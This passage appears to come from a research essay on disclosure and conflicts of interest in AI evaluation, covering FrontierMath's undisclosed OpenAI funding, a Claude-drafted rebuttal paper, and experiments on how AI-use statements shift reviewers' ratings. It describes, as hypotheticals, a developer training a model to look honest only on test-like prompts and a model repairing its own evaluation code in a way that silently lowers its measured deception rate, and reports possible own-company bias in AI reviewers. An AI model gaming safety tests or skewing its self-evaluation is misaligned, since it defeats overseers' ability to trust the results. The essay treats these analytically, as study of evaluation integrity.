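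Selective publication is the hardest to measure, because the evidence is missing by definition. *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026), a news report, describes a study by John Ioannidis of 317 AI start-ups that had reached a value of more than $1 billion. Over half had never led a scientific paper or preprint. This shows how little many companies publish, but not that they suppress bad news. Ioannidis didn't count blog posts and technical reports, which many of the companies prefer, and a company may not publish simply because it gains nothing from doing so.

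Even Cochrane's ratio doesn't fully separate these causes. Sponsored studies could look better because of choices made within each study, or because companies don't publish the disappointing ones.

### Developers' results compared with outsiders'

Nobody appears to have tested for a sponsorship effect in AI safety research. Several teams have compared how developers and outsiders report tests, but none set out to learn whether developers get more favorable results for their own models.

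Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, gathered about 102,000 published test results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of model-test pairs, only one party had reported a score. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5%. Reuel and colleagues don't say whether developers' scores tended to be higher.

A gap between a developer's score and an outsider's wouldn't prove bias, because outsiders' scores also differ from one another. Hugging Face and Arcadia Impact, neither of which built Llama 3.2, reported scores of 20.9% and 61.8% for the model on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. *Rufus-Air* (2026) gives a similar example of a model that scored 58.29 on a test in an Nvidia report and 45.34 on the test owner's leaderboard.

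*Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) collected 5,371 scores reported by developers and matched 824 outside scores to the same models and tests. The paper used them to study how to combine tests into a ranking, but the same data could give a rough estimate of the average gap between developers' scores and outside ones. That comparison would mostly cover general ability and tell us little about deception or other safety risks.

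Third-party evaluations are also scarce. *The novelty exposed* (2026) reviewed 40 technical reports on models that anyone can download and found such evaluations in only eight. Developers of closed models decide who gets access and in what form (*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, 2026). The Coalition for Independent Technology Research surveyed its members for *State of Independent Technology Research 2026* (2026), and 72% of the AI researchers named developers' lack of transparency as a major barrier.

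A proper test would have developers examine one another's models as well as their own. Suppose Brackwater and a rival, Ferrow, both measure deception in Heron and in Ferrow's model, Kite. They use the same requests and the same rules for grading:

| | Deception rate for Heron | Deception rate for Kite |
|---|---|---|
| Brackwater's measurement | 4% | 9% |
| Ferrow's measurement | 7% | 6% |

The two measurements of a rival's model add up to 16, and the two measurements of a developer's own model add up to 10. Half the difference, 3 percentage points, is the average advantage a model gets when its own developer tests it. If one team is stricter with every model, that affects both sums equally and cancels out, as does any real difference between Heron and Kite.

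The 3 points could still mean that the developers were lenient with themselves or harsh with each other. An independent team could help settle this by running the same tests. If it found 7% for Heron and 9% for Kite, leniency would be the more likely explanation, while 4% and 6% would suggest harshness. The agreement that OpenAI and Anthropic nearly reached in September 2026 could supply some of the data if they let an outsider take part.

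Differences in how well the teams know the model could confuse the result. *Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis of Superficial Mycoses*, a review of AI for fungal skin infections, warns that a tool's developers get better accuracy from it because they know how to use it. In a safety test, the same skill could make a model look worse, since Brackwater's staff may know best how to get Heron to deceive someone. Their skill could hide their leniency, so all the teams would need the same access and instructions.

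The teams would also have to register every test in advance and publish every result, or a developer could withhold the embarrassing ones. Finally, readers who don't know who wrote each report should rate how reassuring its conclusions are, because two teams can measure the same 7% and describe it very differently. In Cochrane's review, the sponsored studies' conclusions were a weak point.

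## Three cases: FrontierMath, an AI named as author, and developers testing their own models

Three well-documented cases show what can go wrong when a disclosure is late, misleading or incomplete. The first two aren't safety studies, but both concern tests of AI models and raise problems that safety researchers also face.

### FrontierMath and OpenAI

In November 2024, the research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished maths problems for testing AI models. The preprint didn't mention OpenAI. More than 60 mathematicians contributed, and Epoch AI had them sign confidentiality agreements and avoid emailing about the problems, to keep the problems out of AI training data.

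On December 20, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported that it had solved just over 25% of FrontierMath. Earlier models had solved less than 2%, according to *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’* (Meyer, 2025). A few hours before the announcement, Epoch AI posted a new version of the preprint that thanked OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark".

In January 2025, a contractor for Epoch AI complained on LessWrong that many contributors hadn't known about OpenAI's involvement. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised and said the contract had prevented earlier disclosure. He also confirmed that OpenAI could see a large fraction of the problems and solutions, under a verbal agreement not to train models on them.

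Epoch AI then published a fuller account, *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. It reported that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them and had the solutions to all but a set of 50. Epoch AI could test any company's model on the problems, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share them with anyone else. It also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly, which it had requested before the November launch, but it got an answer only shortly before the o3 announcement.

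The contract explains less than the apology suggested. Epoch AI acknowledged that the contract allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was paying for the work, but it told only some of them. It could presumably also have delayed the launch until OpenAI permitted disclosure. Besiroglu also described the 50 withheld problems as a safeguard already in place while Epoch AI was still finishing them.

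### Harm to contributors and harm to readers

The secrecy wronged the contributors even if OpenAI obtained its 25% score honestly. Some mathematicians might have refused to help a developer measure its progress, particularly if they thought they were helping to warn the public about it. Others might have asked OpenAI for more money than they accepted from a nonprofit. They needed to know about the sponsor before they wrote any problems, so even a complete funding statement in the November preprint would have come too late for them.

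Readers mainly needed to know that OpenAI had access to FrontierMath's questions and answers and that its rivals did not. A line naming OpenAI as the funder would have satisfied most rules on funding statements without revealing this.

Access to a benchmark's problems can inflate a developer's score even if the developer never trains on them. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a model on 300 problems, and each version would solve 20% of such problems on average. If luck on each problem is independent, the best of the 20 will score about 24%, and the developer may well release that one. The real effect would probably be smaller, because versions of the same model tend to solve the same problems. Nat McAleese of OpenAI said that the company had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o3 at all. That is plausible, since there was little time to do so, but readers in December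 had no reason to ask whether it had.

The 50 withheld problems are useful for detecting gross cheating but not a small advantage, because a score of 25% on them has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, thought OpenAI's score was genuine but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it before running its own test.

If the preprint had included the sentence "OpenAI paid for these problems, owns them and can see the solutions," a careful reader would have treated the 25% score as provisional and been wary of comparing it with the scores of other companies' models. She would not have had grounds to dismiss it.

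Epoch AI promised in a statement to tell all future contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to publish both without being asked. This is the right remedy because it protects contributors as well as readers. The statement also disclosed that the investor Nat Friedman had funded a pilot version.

A developer wants a high score on FrontierMath, which measures ability, and usually wants a low rate of bad behaviour on a safety test. Seeing the questions helps with both. If Brackwater paid an outside group to write the 600 requests and kept a copy, it could train Heron to admit failure on requests like those and leave it as deceptive as before on others. The grading of a safety test is also easier to distort, because someone has to decide whether an evasive reply counts as a lie, whereas a program can check the answer to a maths problem. A paper would need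 to declare any influence the sponsor had over that decision, as well as the sponsor's access to the questions.

### The paper with Claude as first author

In June 2025, Apple researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study of "reasoning models", which write out long working before they answer. It tested models on puzzles of increasing size and found that their accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain point. A reply dated June 10 appeared on arXiv under the names "C. Opus, Anthropic" and "A. Lawsen, Open Philanthropy". C. Opus was Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4, and Alex Lawsen worked on AI governance at Open Philanthropy, which funds research and charities.

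The revised version of *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) explains who did what. Lawsen had the main idea, ran the experiments, gave feedback and noticed the most important mistake in Apple's study. Claude did "the bulk of the writing". Lawsen thought Claude deserved to be first author but removed its name because arXiv, like nearly every other outlet, doesn't allow AI authors. Claude now appears only in the contribution note and the acknowledgements.

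#### How people read it

Many readers took the reply seriously. VentureBeat's *Do reasoning models really think or not* presented it as a new paper that a reasoning model had co-authored. Others missed the AI author and thought Anthropic was responding. The newsletter post *The Anthropic Rebuttal* described it as a challenge to Apple from "the makers of Claude". The trade publication RCR Wireless also attributed the paper to Anthropic in *Anthropic fires back* (Blackman, 2025). It then added a correction, but could only guess at Claude's role, calling the paper "AI-reasoned and human-edited, presumably".

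Lawsen then explained that he had meant the paper as an obvious joke. The Decoder reports that he called its spread "kind of scary". Kellogg (2025), in *Claude’s rebuttal to Apple’s recent paper went viral*, quotes Lawsen recalling that a researcher told him conference reviewers regularly see submissions of about this quality. Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, writes that people were still sharing it as a real refutation after the joke was revealed.

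Even if the paper began as a joke, a reader could reasonably wonder which parts Lawsen believed, because the revised version corrects the errors but keeps the overall conclusion and argues for it at length.

#### The errors, and who made them

The worst error concerned the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs. Solving it with *N* disks takes at least 2^*N* − 1 moves. The reply argued that models failed because the answers were too long for their output limits, which models measure in tokens (short pieces of text). It assumed that a model had to write out the whole list of moves so far at every step. In practice, as commenters pointed out, models write the list once. At 10 tokens per move, the difference is enormous:

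| Disks | Moves | Tokens if the model writes the list once | Tokens if it rewrites the list at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 63 | 630 | 20,160 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 326,400 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | About 84 million |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | About 336 million |

Under the mistaken assumption, models with a 64,000-token limit would run out of space at seven disks, close to where most of them began to fail. The corrected calculation gives them enough space for 12 disks. Most models failed before nine, so the limit can't explain their failures. The first version also listed 5 tokens per move, but its formulas used 10.

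The correction removed the paper's main explanation, and Lawsen replaced it with the claim that models choose to stop early. The evidence was a model's remark that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Sukhareva (2025), in *Thinking about ‘the illusion of thinking’*, objects that the remark came from a single social media post. The first version had concluded that "models cannot output more tokens than their context limits allow"; the corresponding line in the revised version instead credits models with "some awareness of their own context limits".

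Many commenters blamed Claude for the mistakes, but the most serious one came from a human. Lawsen explains in a footnote that someone who read the draft had suggested the bad assumption, and that Claude's own version of the passage had assumed the model writes the list once. A declaration that a model wrote the text doesn't show whether a person or the model introduced a particular error.

The reply's best point came from Lawsen. In Apple's River Crossing puzzle, pairs of people must cross a river under rules about who may be left with whom. With a three-person boat, the puzzle has no solution for more than five pairs, but Apple's researchers had tested larger groups and counted the models' answers as failures. A later replication, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), confirmed the problem and tested only solvable versions. In response to critics, Apple's researchers also restricted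 their analysis to fewer than six pairs, though they said only that larger groups made the puzzle "less suitable". Sukhareva agrees that Apple made an error but notes that the models were already failing on smaller, solvable versions.

Safety researchers can make the same mistake. Brackwater's 600 requests are impossible by design, and the correct response is to say so. A grader that counted every unfinished task as a failure would penalise Heron's honest answers.

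#### What a better declaration would have said

The original byline drew attention to Claude but also gave the misleading impression that the reply came from Anthropic. A reader could have discounted it as a developer defending its product, even though the human author worked elsewhere. Apple also had a commercial interest, since it was testing competitors' models, but readers could easily see that from its researchers' affiliation.

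The byline didn't make clear that Claude Opus 4 was writing about its own abilities, which was a further reason for caution. It was one of several models that Lawsen had asked for a short program that solves the 15-disk puzzle. He reported very high accuracy, but ran too few trials for a firm conclusion. Lawsen ran the tests himself, so Claude's role as an author probably didn't affect the results, but it could have affected how favourably the paper described them.

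A more useful declaration would have read: "Claude Opus 4 wrote most of this text and is one of the models we tested. Anthropic had no part in the paper. Nobody has checked the calculations." The last sentence would have changed a careful reader's judgement the most. That reader could still have accepted the River Crossing argument, because anyone can check whether a puzzle has a solution.

### Anthropic's tests of its own models

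OpenAI's 25% on FrontierMath came from a developer testing its own model, as do many safety results. Two of Anthropic's disclosures are useful examples. Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.6 helped to debug its own evaluation, and it reported the Mythos Preview test of whether Claude favours transcripts labelled as Claude's.

Both appeared on the company's own website. If the same staff submitted such a study to a medical journal that follows ICMJE's recommendations, they would have to fill in a formal disclosure:

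| | Report on a developer's website | Paper in a journal that follows ICMJE |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | Obvious from the site | Title page and disclosure form |
| Shares | Up to the company | Disclosure form |
| Outside co-authors | Up to the company | Title page, with each author's own disclosures and access to the data |
| AI assistance | Up to the company; Anthropic disclosed the debugging | Cover letter and paper, with the tool and its purpose |

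The journal would get more financial information, but that probably wouldn't change the view of a careful reader much, since most would already guess that many Anthropic employees own shares. An outside co-author could make more difference if the paper said whether she had seen the raw answers or only a summary.

The debugging matters more, because a sensible-looking repair can unintentionally change a result. Suppose 60 of Heron's 600 answers, or 10%, are deceptive. The test program crashes on 30 unusually long answers, and Heron fixes it by skipping them. If 20 of those 30 were deceptive, the program now finds 40 deceptive answers among 570, or 7%. A person could read the repaired code, see that it runs and approve it without noticing that the result had changed.

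Anthropic's admission about Opus 4.6 should therefore make readers more cautious, and Anthropic deserves credit for volunteering it. But even ICMJE's rules wouldn't have required the company to say whether the repairs changed any results. To judge that, a reader would need a statement like this one, in which the numbers are invented: "Claude Opus 4.6 made 14 repairs to the test software. An engineer who had not worked on the model reviewed all of them, and we ran the tests again without the three that affected which answers were counted." If the results barely changed, the reader could stop worrying about the debugging.

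The Mythos Preview test comes closer to this, since it measured a bias of less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, and readers can judge whether that matters. A bias that small hardly affects an average score. It could matter if a developer counts every transcript above a fixed score as safe and many transcripts fall just short of it, so a report should also give the number of verdicts that would change.

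### Why the cases don't give a rate

All these cases became public in unusual ways. A contractor complained about FrontierMath, Lawsen's joke went viral and he explained it himself, and Anthropic chose to disclose the debugging. Cases that nobody revealed are missing here, and they may be very rare or very common.

Suppose researchers publish 2,000 papers that test AI models. We should expect one scandal if 0.1% of them hide an important sponsor and half of those cases come to light, or if 10% do and only 1 in 200 cases comes to light. FrontierMath fits both scenarios equally well, although the second has a hundred times as many hidden sponsors.

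The only evidence here about how often anything happens is the remark Lawsen relayed about conference submissions, which is one reviewer's impression of quality, not a count of undeclared AI use.

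## Experiments on how AI-use statements change judgements of a paper

Many authors who don't disclose their AI use seem to expect that disclosing it would count against them. A disclosure penalty is a drop in a reader's rating of a work caused by the disclosure alone. Researchers have measured such penalties in workplaces, in news and, since autumn 2026, in peer review by AI models.

### Trust in people who disclose AI use

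Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, including students, legal analysts, hiring managers and investors. In every experiment, participants placed less trust in someone who disclosed using AI. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when the firms' advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less when the designers disclosed it.

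Trust fell even when people said they had used AI only for proofreading or that a human had reviewed the output, which are the reassurances authors usually put in an AI-use statement. The drop was slightly smaller among participants with a positive view of technology.

The University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025) attributes the loss of trust to lost legitimacy. People still expect human effort in writing and thinking, so work seems less proper when someone admits that a machine did part of it. A follow-up by Schilke and Reimann, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, divides legitimacy into typicality (whether people in that job normally work this way), commitment (whether the person seems dedicated to the job) and authenticity (whether the result reflects the person's own judgement). Disclosure lowered all three, along with trust, in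 an experiment with invented scenarios and in a replication.

If this explanation is right, the penalty should depend on what is normal in a field. Polishing a paper with AI is now ordinary in machine learning, so admitting it shouldn't lower trust in an author much. Letting an AI agent run the experiments is less common, and it leaves readers less sure how much effort and judgement the authors contributed. These studies measured trust in a person, which can fall without changing anyone's opinion of the work. For example, a student may trust the professor less and still think the grade was fair.

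Trust fell furthest when a third party revealed the AI use, for example after running a detector, rather than the author disclosing it. Even so, an author who cares only about being trusted can do better by staying silent. Suppose that disclosure lowers her readers' trust by 20% and that exposure would lower it by 30% (the second figure is invented). Silence then loses her less trust on average unless the chance of exposure is above two thirds. Schilke and Reimann suggest in the University of Arizona article that strict enforcement with AI detectors could push people towards disclosure. That might work for AI-written text, but not for AI grading or experiments, which detectors can't identify.

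### Readers trained in machine learning

One experiment with readers closer to actual reviewers seems to contradict all this. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) recruited 69 people trained in machine learning, most of whom had or were working towards a doctorate. They prepared three versions of the abstracts of 150 machine-learning papers from before ChatGPT: the authors' original, one edited by a language model, and one the model generated from the rest of the paper.

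Each participant rated three abstracts, one of each kind, on 18 statements such as "The abstract is trustworthy". About half of the participants learned how each abstract had been written. The others had to guess and were right 35 times out of 98, where chance would give about 33. They identified three of the 33 abstracts that the model had generated.

People who knew the authorship gave higher ratings. The table shows average trust on a scale from −2 to +2:

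| Who wrote the abstract | Readers who guessed | Readers who were told | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.38 | 0.78 | +0.40 |
| Humans, with AI editing | 0.28 | 0.83 | +0.55 |
| AI | 0.51 | 0.54 | +0.03 |

The readers then saw all three versions of an abstract side by side. Of those who knew the authorship, 55% chose the AI-edited version, while those who had guessed it showed no clear preference.

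Akpinar and colleagues conclude that transparency raised trust and that disclosure isn't always penalised. They suggest that readers who don't know who wrote a text try to work it out and pay less attention to the text's merits. One participant thought a human-written abstract was by a non-native English speaker, then decided it might be AI-generated. A paper that declares nothing may therefore also arouse suspicion, which complicates the worry that declaring language help exposes non-native speakers to bias.

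But the experiment doesn't show that an AI-use statement helps a paper, because the informed group saw a label on every abstract and trust in the human-written ones also rose, by 0.40 points. At a conference, papers labelled "written by humans" would compete with papers labelled "written by AI", so it is fairer to compare the effects of the two labels. The AI label raised trust by 0.37 points less than the human label, which looks like a penalty for AI-generated text. The label for AI editing raised trust by 0.15 points more than the human label.

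The guessing group also isn't much like ordinary readers, because people who know a survey will ask them to spot AI text have a reason to be suspicious. Most reviewers presumably start with the paper's claims instead.

None of these gaps is reliable, since each average in the table is based on only about 35 ratings. The significance tests compare the averages with zero, not the two groups with each other. The model was Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model far behind current systems, so readers might react differently to abstracts written by a newer one. The research team did the work at Amazon, which sells AI services, and 16 of the participants worked there too. The participants included many AI professionals, who may be unusually comfortable with AI writing.

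### Editing, generation and detail

Readers also minded AI editing less than AI generation in other experiments, including two from 2024 that Leysen and colleagues summarise. Zhuoyan Li and co-authors found that readers marked down AI-generated writing more than AI-edited writing. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi found that people judged news headlines less favourably when they were labelled "AI-generated", mainly because they took the label to mean that AI had done everything. If an author writes "we used ChatGPT" without saying what for, readers may therefore assume more AI use than there was and judge the paper more harshly.

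Researchers seem to make a similar distinction. Mirończuk reports that more than 90% of academics in *Nature*'s poll considered AI editing and translation acceptable in at least some conditions, while generating text was more controversial.

The effect of disclosure also depends on the kind of writing. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), 261 people judged a fictitious author before and after learning that AI had written the text. After learning this, they found the author less trustworthy, competent, caring and likeable, especially when the writing was emotional or personal. Participants who knew more about AI were more tolerant. Both findings suggest that disclosure would lower ratings less in machine learning, where the writing is impersonal and the reviewers know AI well.

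More detail could increase the penalty. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), Prajod, Cools and colleagues showed 40 people news stories with no disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one. Trust, measured by a questionnaire, fell only with the detailed disclosure. This is a possible reason against asking safety authors to name their models and describe their checks. But the news readers may have learned from the detail mainly that AI did more than they had assumed, while a reviewer who learns that a person regraded 100 of the answers an AI had graded gets evidence about whether the AI graded well. This experiment can't settle how reviewers would respond to such evidence.

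A label could lower ratings because readers dislike AI or because they have learned that AI text is worse. Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence against the second explanation in *Accepted with Minor Revisions*. They paid 297 people with computing backgrounds to edit abstracts that came from either published papers or OpenAI's GPT-4o. Another 159 people then judged the edited versions against the published originals, without being told which had started as AI text. The source made no difference to whether they accepted an edited abstract.

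Only the editors in the experiment learned the source of the abstracts, although the experiment is sometimes cited as evidence on disclosure. Knowing that a person had written an abstract led the editors to make fewer changes to it.

### AI-style text in real reviews

Real reviewers give lower scores to papers that contain a lot of AI-style text. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) studied more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. They estimated AI use from word frequencies and counted a text as AI-assisted if the estimate exceeded 15%. At ICLR in 2024 and 2025, reviewers who showed no sign of using AI gave AI-assisted papers an average of 4.15 out of 10, compared with 5.12 for other papers.

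To separate the effect of AI text from the quality of the research, Sharma and colleagues set aside one human review of each paper and used its rating as a measure of quality. Among papers this review rated 3 or lower, the other human reviewers rated the AI-assisted ones about a point lower than the rest. The gap almost vanished among papers it rated 8 or higher.

Reviewers may penalise AI text only in weak papers, but these results don't establish that, because one review is a poor measure of quality. Some papers in the bottom group were good papers that drew a harsh reviewer, and these were probably rarer among the AI-assisted papers, which were weaker overall. The other reviewers would then have rated the AI-assisted papers in that group lower even without bias. In the top group, the finding of almost no gap rests on only 29 AI-assisted papers.

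The flagged papers were also unusual, making up just 3.3% of papers at the latest ICLR in the study. Word counts probably miss light polishing, so the flagged authors were probably the heaviest AI users or the least careful. Sharma and colleagues analysed the text and not authors' statements about AI use, so the study can't show what happens to someone who uses AI lightly and says so.

### AI reviewers and the statement alone

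The experiment with the most realistic AI-use statements tested AI reviewers instead of people. Leysen and colleagues took 150 papers submitted to ICLR 2027 and changed only the text of the AI-use section. The baseline version read, "No generative AI tools were used in this work." Other versions described levels of AI use found in real statements, from writing help to a research agent, and one said that AI had done everything.

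Six AI models filled in a form based on ICLR's, with an overall rating from 0 to 10 in steps of two. Five were language models from Anthropic and Google. The sixth, Jev, gives a probability for each possible answer and writes no text. Each model reviewed every version assigned to it twice, which made 23,652 reviews at a cost of about $1,380. The table gives the range of average rating changes compared with the statement of no AI use:

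| What the statement said AI did | Change in rating | Significant drop |
|---|---|---|
| Polished the writing | −0.07 to +0.13 | None |
| Wrote and edited code | −0.03 to +0.09 | None |
| Gave research help, including analysis and interpretation | −0.05 to +0.05 | None |
| Planned and ran the experiments as an agent | −0.48 to +0.03 | Jev, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon |
| Did everything | −4.12 to −0.22 | All six |

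For the first three rows, the 95% confidence intervals rule out an average drop of more than 0.21 points, which is reassuring for most authors. It is less reassuring for papers like the Brackwater one, because the team saved money by not showing Sonnet and Argon the statements about code and research help. These are two of the three models that penalised agents, so they were the most likely to penalise research help too.

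The agent statement was more specific than most real ones, which tend to be vague about the AI's share of the work. In it, the AI planned and ran the experiments, analysed the results and drafted the text, while the authors reviewed each step. An author who described the same work only as "polishing" would have avoided the penalty. The version in which AI did everything also omitted the usual sentence in which the authors take responsibility, which may explain part of that drop.

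Penalties were often smaller when a model had to write a full review before giving its rating. Argon's penalty for an agent fell from 0.48 to 0.32 points, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's penalty for an AI author fell from 4.12 to 0.51. Perhaps a model relies less on the statement when it has just listed a paper's strengths and weaknesses. A conference that uses AI reviewers could easily ask for the review before the rating.

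#### Naming the model

Safety papers usually need to say which model did the work, and naming it sometimes changed the ratings. Jev's average rating, weighted by its probabilities, fell by 0.44 points when the statement mentioned an unnamed agent, 0.73 when it named ChatGPT, and about 0.3 when it named Claude or Gemini. When asked only for a rating, Claude Haiku 5.5 rated papers significantly lower if the statement named ChatGPT or Gemini, but not if it named Claude. Gemini 3.8 Flash did so only for ChatGPT.

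This could be a mild preference for models from the reviewer's own company, but Flash didn't significantly penalise Claude either, and the differences are small. None of the reviewers were OpenAI models, so we don't know whether one would have treated ChatGPT more favourably. This would be worth testing, because an AI reviewer may one day rate a safety paper about a rival company's model.

Leysen and colleagues disclosed that Claude Opus 5.5 helped design the experiment, wrote the code, assisted with the analysis and drafted the text. Two of the six reviewers were Claude models. The team plans to release the code if the paper is accepted, which would allow outsiders to check it.

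#### How much AI reviewers matter

Few conferences let AI reviewers make decisions, but human reviewers often use AI to help them read papers. In the survey by Kim and colleagues, 91.5% of ICML reviewers under the looser rule reported using a language model, and understanding the paper was one of the most common uses. In 2026, the AAAI conference showed its decision-makers an AI review of each of 22,977 papers. Either practice could let an AI model's bias against agents affect a decision, for instance through a summary that overemphasizes the AI-use statement.

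### How a small penalty can reject a paper

A drop of 0.2 points on a ten-point scale sounds harmless. To see what it could do, Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference where a single AI reviewer decides everything and accepts the best 27.4% of papers, the acceptance rate at ICLR 2026. With 150 papers, that means 41 places. The simulation works like this:

1. Every paper starts with the statement of no AI use. One review of each paper sets the ranking, and the top 41 get in.
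2. One accepted paper switches to the agent statement, and a review of that version replaces its old rating.
3. The paper loses its place if it now ranks below the best rejected paper.
4. It gets its old rating back, and the next accepted paper takes its turn.

AI reviewers aren't fully consistent, so a second review can lead to a paper's rejection even if the statement stays the same. To account for this, the team also replaced each accepted paper's rating with the one from its other no-AI review, and subtracted the share of papers that were rejected as a result.

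An invented example shows how a small average penalty can lead to many rejections. Suppose 41 papers score 8 and are accepted, while 60 of the rejected papers score 6. The agent statement lowers the scores of four accepted papers by one level, to 6, and doesn't affect the other 37. The average penalty is 8/41, or about 0.2 points. But the four papers now tie with 60 rejected papers, and a random draw among all 64 fills the four open places. Nearly all four would lose their places, which is about 10% of the accepted papers.

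The real ratings followed much the same pattern. When asked for a rating alone, Argon lowered its ratings of 44 papers, raised eight and left 95 unchanged. In the simulation, the agent statement made Argon reject 16 percentage points more of the accepted papers than re-reviewing alone did. This increase ranged from 8 to 18 points across the settings with a significant rating penalty, or roughly three to seven of the 41 accepted papers. The estimates are rough. Sonnet's 18-point increase has a confidence interval of 7 to 33 points, and its 10-point increase after a written review wasn't significant.

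The agent statement caused far more rejections when ratings were on a finer scale. Jev's most likely rating is always one of the six levels, and on that scale the statement raised the rejection rate by 13 points. Jev's probability-weighted average can fall anywhere between those levels, and when that average was used, the statement raised the rejection rate by 77 points. The statement lowered the average for 144 of the 150 papers, and many accepted papers had been just above the cutoff. If a conference used such averages to break ties, even a slight prejudice could lead it to reject nearly all papers that honestly report using agents.

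The effect would be smaller at real conferences. If one reviewer in four were an AI that took off 0.48 points, the paper's average would fall by 0.12, and an area chair could ignore it. The simulation also has just one author disclosing an agent while everyone else reports no AI use. If every paper declared an agent and lost the same amount, the ranking wouldn't change, but authors who declare an agent are still a minority.

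Ratings also differed far more between the AI reviewers than they changed with the statement. Jev's most likely rating was a weak accept or better for 99% of the papers, compared with 7% for Haiku. Which AI reviewer an author gets could easily matter more than anything in her AI-use statement. Human committees are inconsistent too. When two committees at NeurIPS 2021 judged the same 882 papers, each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

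### Why the results differ

The experiments asked different people to make different comparisons:

| Study | Who judged | What they saw | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schilke and Reimann's 13 experiments | Students, investors and others | A person's disclosure of AI use | No disclosure | Less trust |
| Prajod and colleagues | 40 news readers | A short or detailed disclosure | No disclosure | Less trust with detail |
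| Akpinar and colleagues | 69 readers trained in machine learning | A label on every abstract | Guessing | Higher ratings |
| Sharma and colleagues | Conference reviewers | AI-style text | Papers with little or no such text | Lower ratings for weak papers |
| Leysen and colleagues | Six AI reviewers | An AI-use statement in a real paper | A statement of no AI use | Lower ratings for agents (three reviewers) and AI authors (all six) |

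The studies probably seem to conflict mostly because they compare disclosure with different things. If readers assume that a paper without a statement used no AI, disclosing AI use makes them judge it less favourably. If they suspect undisclosed AI use, as the guessing group may have done, disclosure can help. ICLR now requires a statement in every paper, so reviewers there compare one statement with another, and their judgements depend on the amount of AI work described in each.

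The studies mostly agree that readers and AI reviewers tolerate editing and object most when AI did everything. The exception is a set of experiments in which trust fell even when people had used AI only for proofreading, but most of the participants judging them weren't researchers, and they were rating a person rather than a paper. Mohapatra and Pruthi found that real statements mostly declare polishing and code, so most authors' fear of a penalty is probably exaggerated. The fear is more reasonable for authors who let an agent do the research, and their disclosures would be the most useful.

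#### When a lower rating is fair

Marking a paper down for disclosed AI use isn't always a mistake. Leysen and colleagues argue that reviewers should judge the data and code regardless of who produced them, just as they wouldn't mark a paper down because a master's student had collected the data. Reviewers who doubt an AI agent should look more closely at the work.

This is good advice when a reviewer can take that closer look, but often she has only a few hours and no access to the raw answers. If experiments run by agents go wrong more often than others, she has some reason to be less confident in the result, just as she would if the authors worked for the company whose model they tested. It would be fair to lower her confidence roughly in proportion to the extra risk, but nobody has measured that risk well enough to say by how much.

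None of these experiments included a statement like Brackwater's, in which the model under test graded its own answers. It would be useful to know whether reviewers notice this problem, because an AI reviewer could wrongly penalize every use of an agent and still overlook self-grading.

#### The missing experiment

No experiment appears to have tested whether an AI-use statement alone changes a human reviewer's rating of a real paper. Leysen and colleagues say they know of none. Mirończuk discusses an experiment on disclosed AI use in research, but its participants weren't experts, and the experimenters acknowledged that researchers, editors and reviewers might respond differently.

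A conference could run the missing experiment without altering anyone's statement by collecting statements as usual and showing them to a random half of the reviewers. Randomising reviewing is feasible at a large conference. At ICML, Kim and colleagues randomly assigned reviewers to different rules on their own AI use and found almost no effect on scores.

The test would need many reviews because human ratings vary widely. In the data from Sharma and colleagues, human reviewers' ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. A simple comparison would need about 1,200 reviews in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.2-point penalty, or about 190 in each half for a 0.5-point penalty. ICML received 24,661 submissions in 2026, so even the papers that declare an agent should supply enough reviews. The organisers could also check separately whether the penalty falls on papers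 where a model graded itself.

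## Experiments on how affiliations and funding statements change judgements

*Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) reports a trial at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* that randomly assigned reviewers to see or not see the authors' conflict-of-interest disclosures. Nobody has run such an experiment on AI-use statements, but this trial is a close equivalent.

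### Reviewers who saw the authors' disclosures

The trial involved 838 reviewers and 1,480 manuscripts over nearly four years. The journal uses double-blind review, and normally only its editors see the ICMJE disclosure forms. During the trial, about half the reviewers received an email within a day of getting the manuscript. The email either gave the exact text of the authors' disclosures or said that the authors had reported no conflicts.

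Reviewers rated how desirable each manuscript was for publication, from 1 to 5. The average rating was 2.70 without the disclosures and 2.74 with them. For manuscripts with declared conflicts, the averages were 2.85 and 2.96, so disclosing the conflict did not lower the average rating. The trial was large enough that its 95% confidence intervals rule out an average drop of more than about 0.05 points, both overall and for manuscripts with declared conflicts.

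In a follow-up survey, the reviewers called conflicts of interest important and believed they could correct for them, although they had not done so in the trial. They estimated that they would have given an average score of 2.67 in the other half of the trial, almost the same as the 2.69 they actually gave.

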